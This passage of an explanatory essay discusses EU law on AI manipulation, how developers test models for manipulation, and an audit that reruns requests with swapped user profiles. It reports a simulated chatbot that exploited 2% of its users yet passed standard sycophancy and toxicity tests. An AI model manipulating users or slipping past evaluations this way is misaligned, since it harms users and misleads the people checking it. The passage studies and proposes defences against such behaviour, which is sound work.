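The EU's AI Act has banned some kinds of manipulation since February 2025. Article 5 covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that have the objective or the effect of distorting people's behaviour, if they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. Because the ban covers effects as well as objectives, it could apply to steering that nobody designed, but a court would have to decide whether a technique a model picked up in training counts as "purposefully" manipulative.

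The ban would probably not cover a chatbot that sells sponsored novels, because each buyer loses so little. But harm to groups also counts, so a regulator might try to add up the small losses of millions of buyers. The regulator would also have to show that the technique changed people's decisions. It can do that with a randomised comparison like the one by Salvi and colleagues, but not with a single conversation. A company that tests its sales chatbot on customers may already have the data.

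Another EU law, Regulation 2024/900, comes closer to requiring companies to disclose how they use a user model. Political advertisers who target people using personal data must tell those people the main parameters and logic used to choose who sees the ad. The regulation doesn't cover chatbots, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest it as a better template for them than the AI label.

Developers can also test a model for manipulation before releasing it, as Anthropic does with a simulated influence campaign. But a model that manipulates only a few users could still pass. The chatbot that exploited 2% of its simulated users passed standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

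A developer could test whether user profiles make advice worse by taking requests from consenting users and running each one twice, once with the user's own profile and once with another user's. Worse advice with one of the profiles would be a warning sign. If 2% of real profiles trigger bad advice, a random sample of 149 has a 95% chance of including at least one that does. A much larger set of invented profiles might include none, because the trigger could be something as arbitrary as a favourite colour. Outside auditors would need the company's help to run this test, since only the company has the real profiles.

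### What protection costs

A program with less information about its users also helps them less. In one trial that Kobsa reviewed, people understood a hypertext better and searched it faster when the program adapted the text to their expertise. A rule against estimating expertise would deprive both beginners and experts of this benefit.

Disclosing a persuader's purpose can also weaken persuasion that benefits people. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that governments might want to use chatbots to inform people and build support. If a health service published its chatbot's instructions, the chatbot might change fewer minds even if its claims were all true.

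Partial limits on data can be worse for users than no limits. In the earlier comparison of LookOut versions, a privacy rule that left the program with rough guesses instead of certainty would lower users' expected utility by 0.14 if the program kept using the operator's utilities, but by only 0.06 if it used the users' own.
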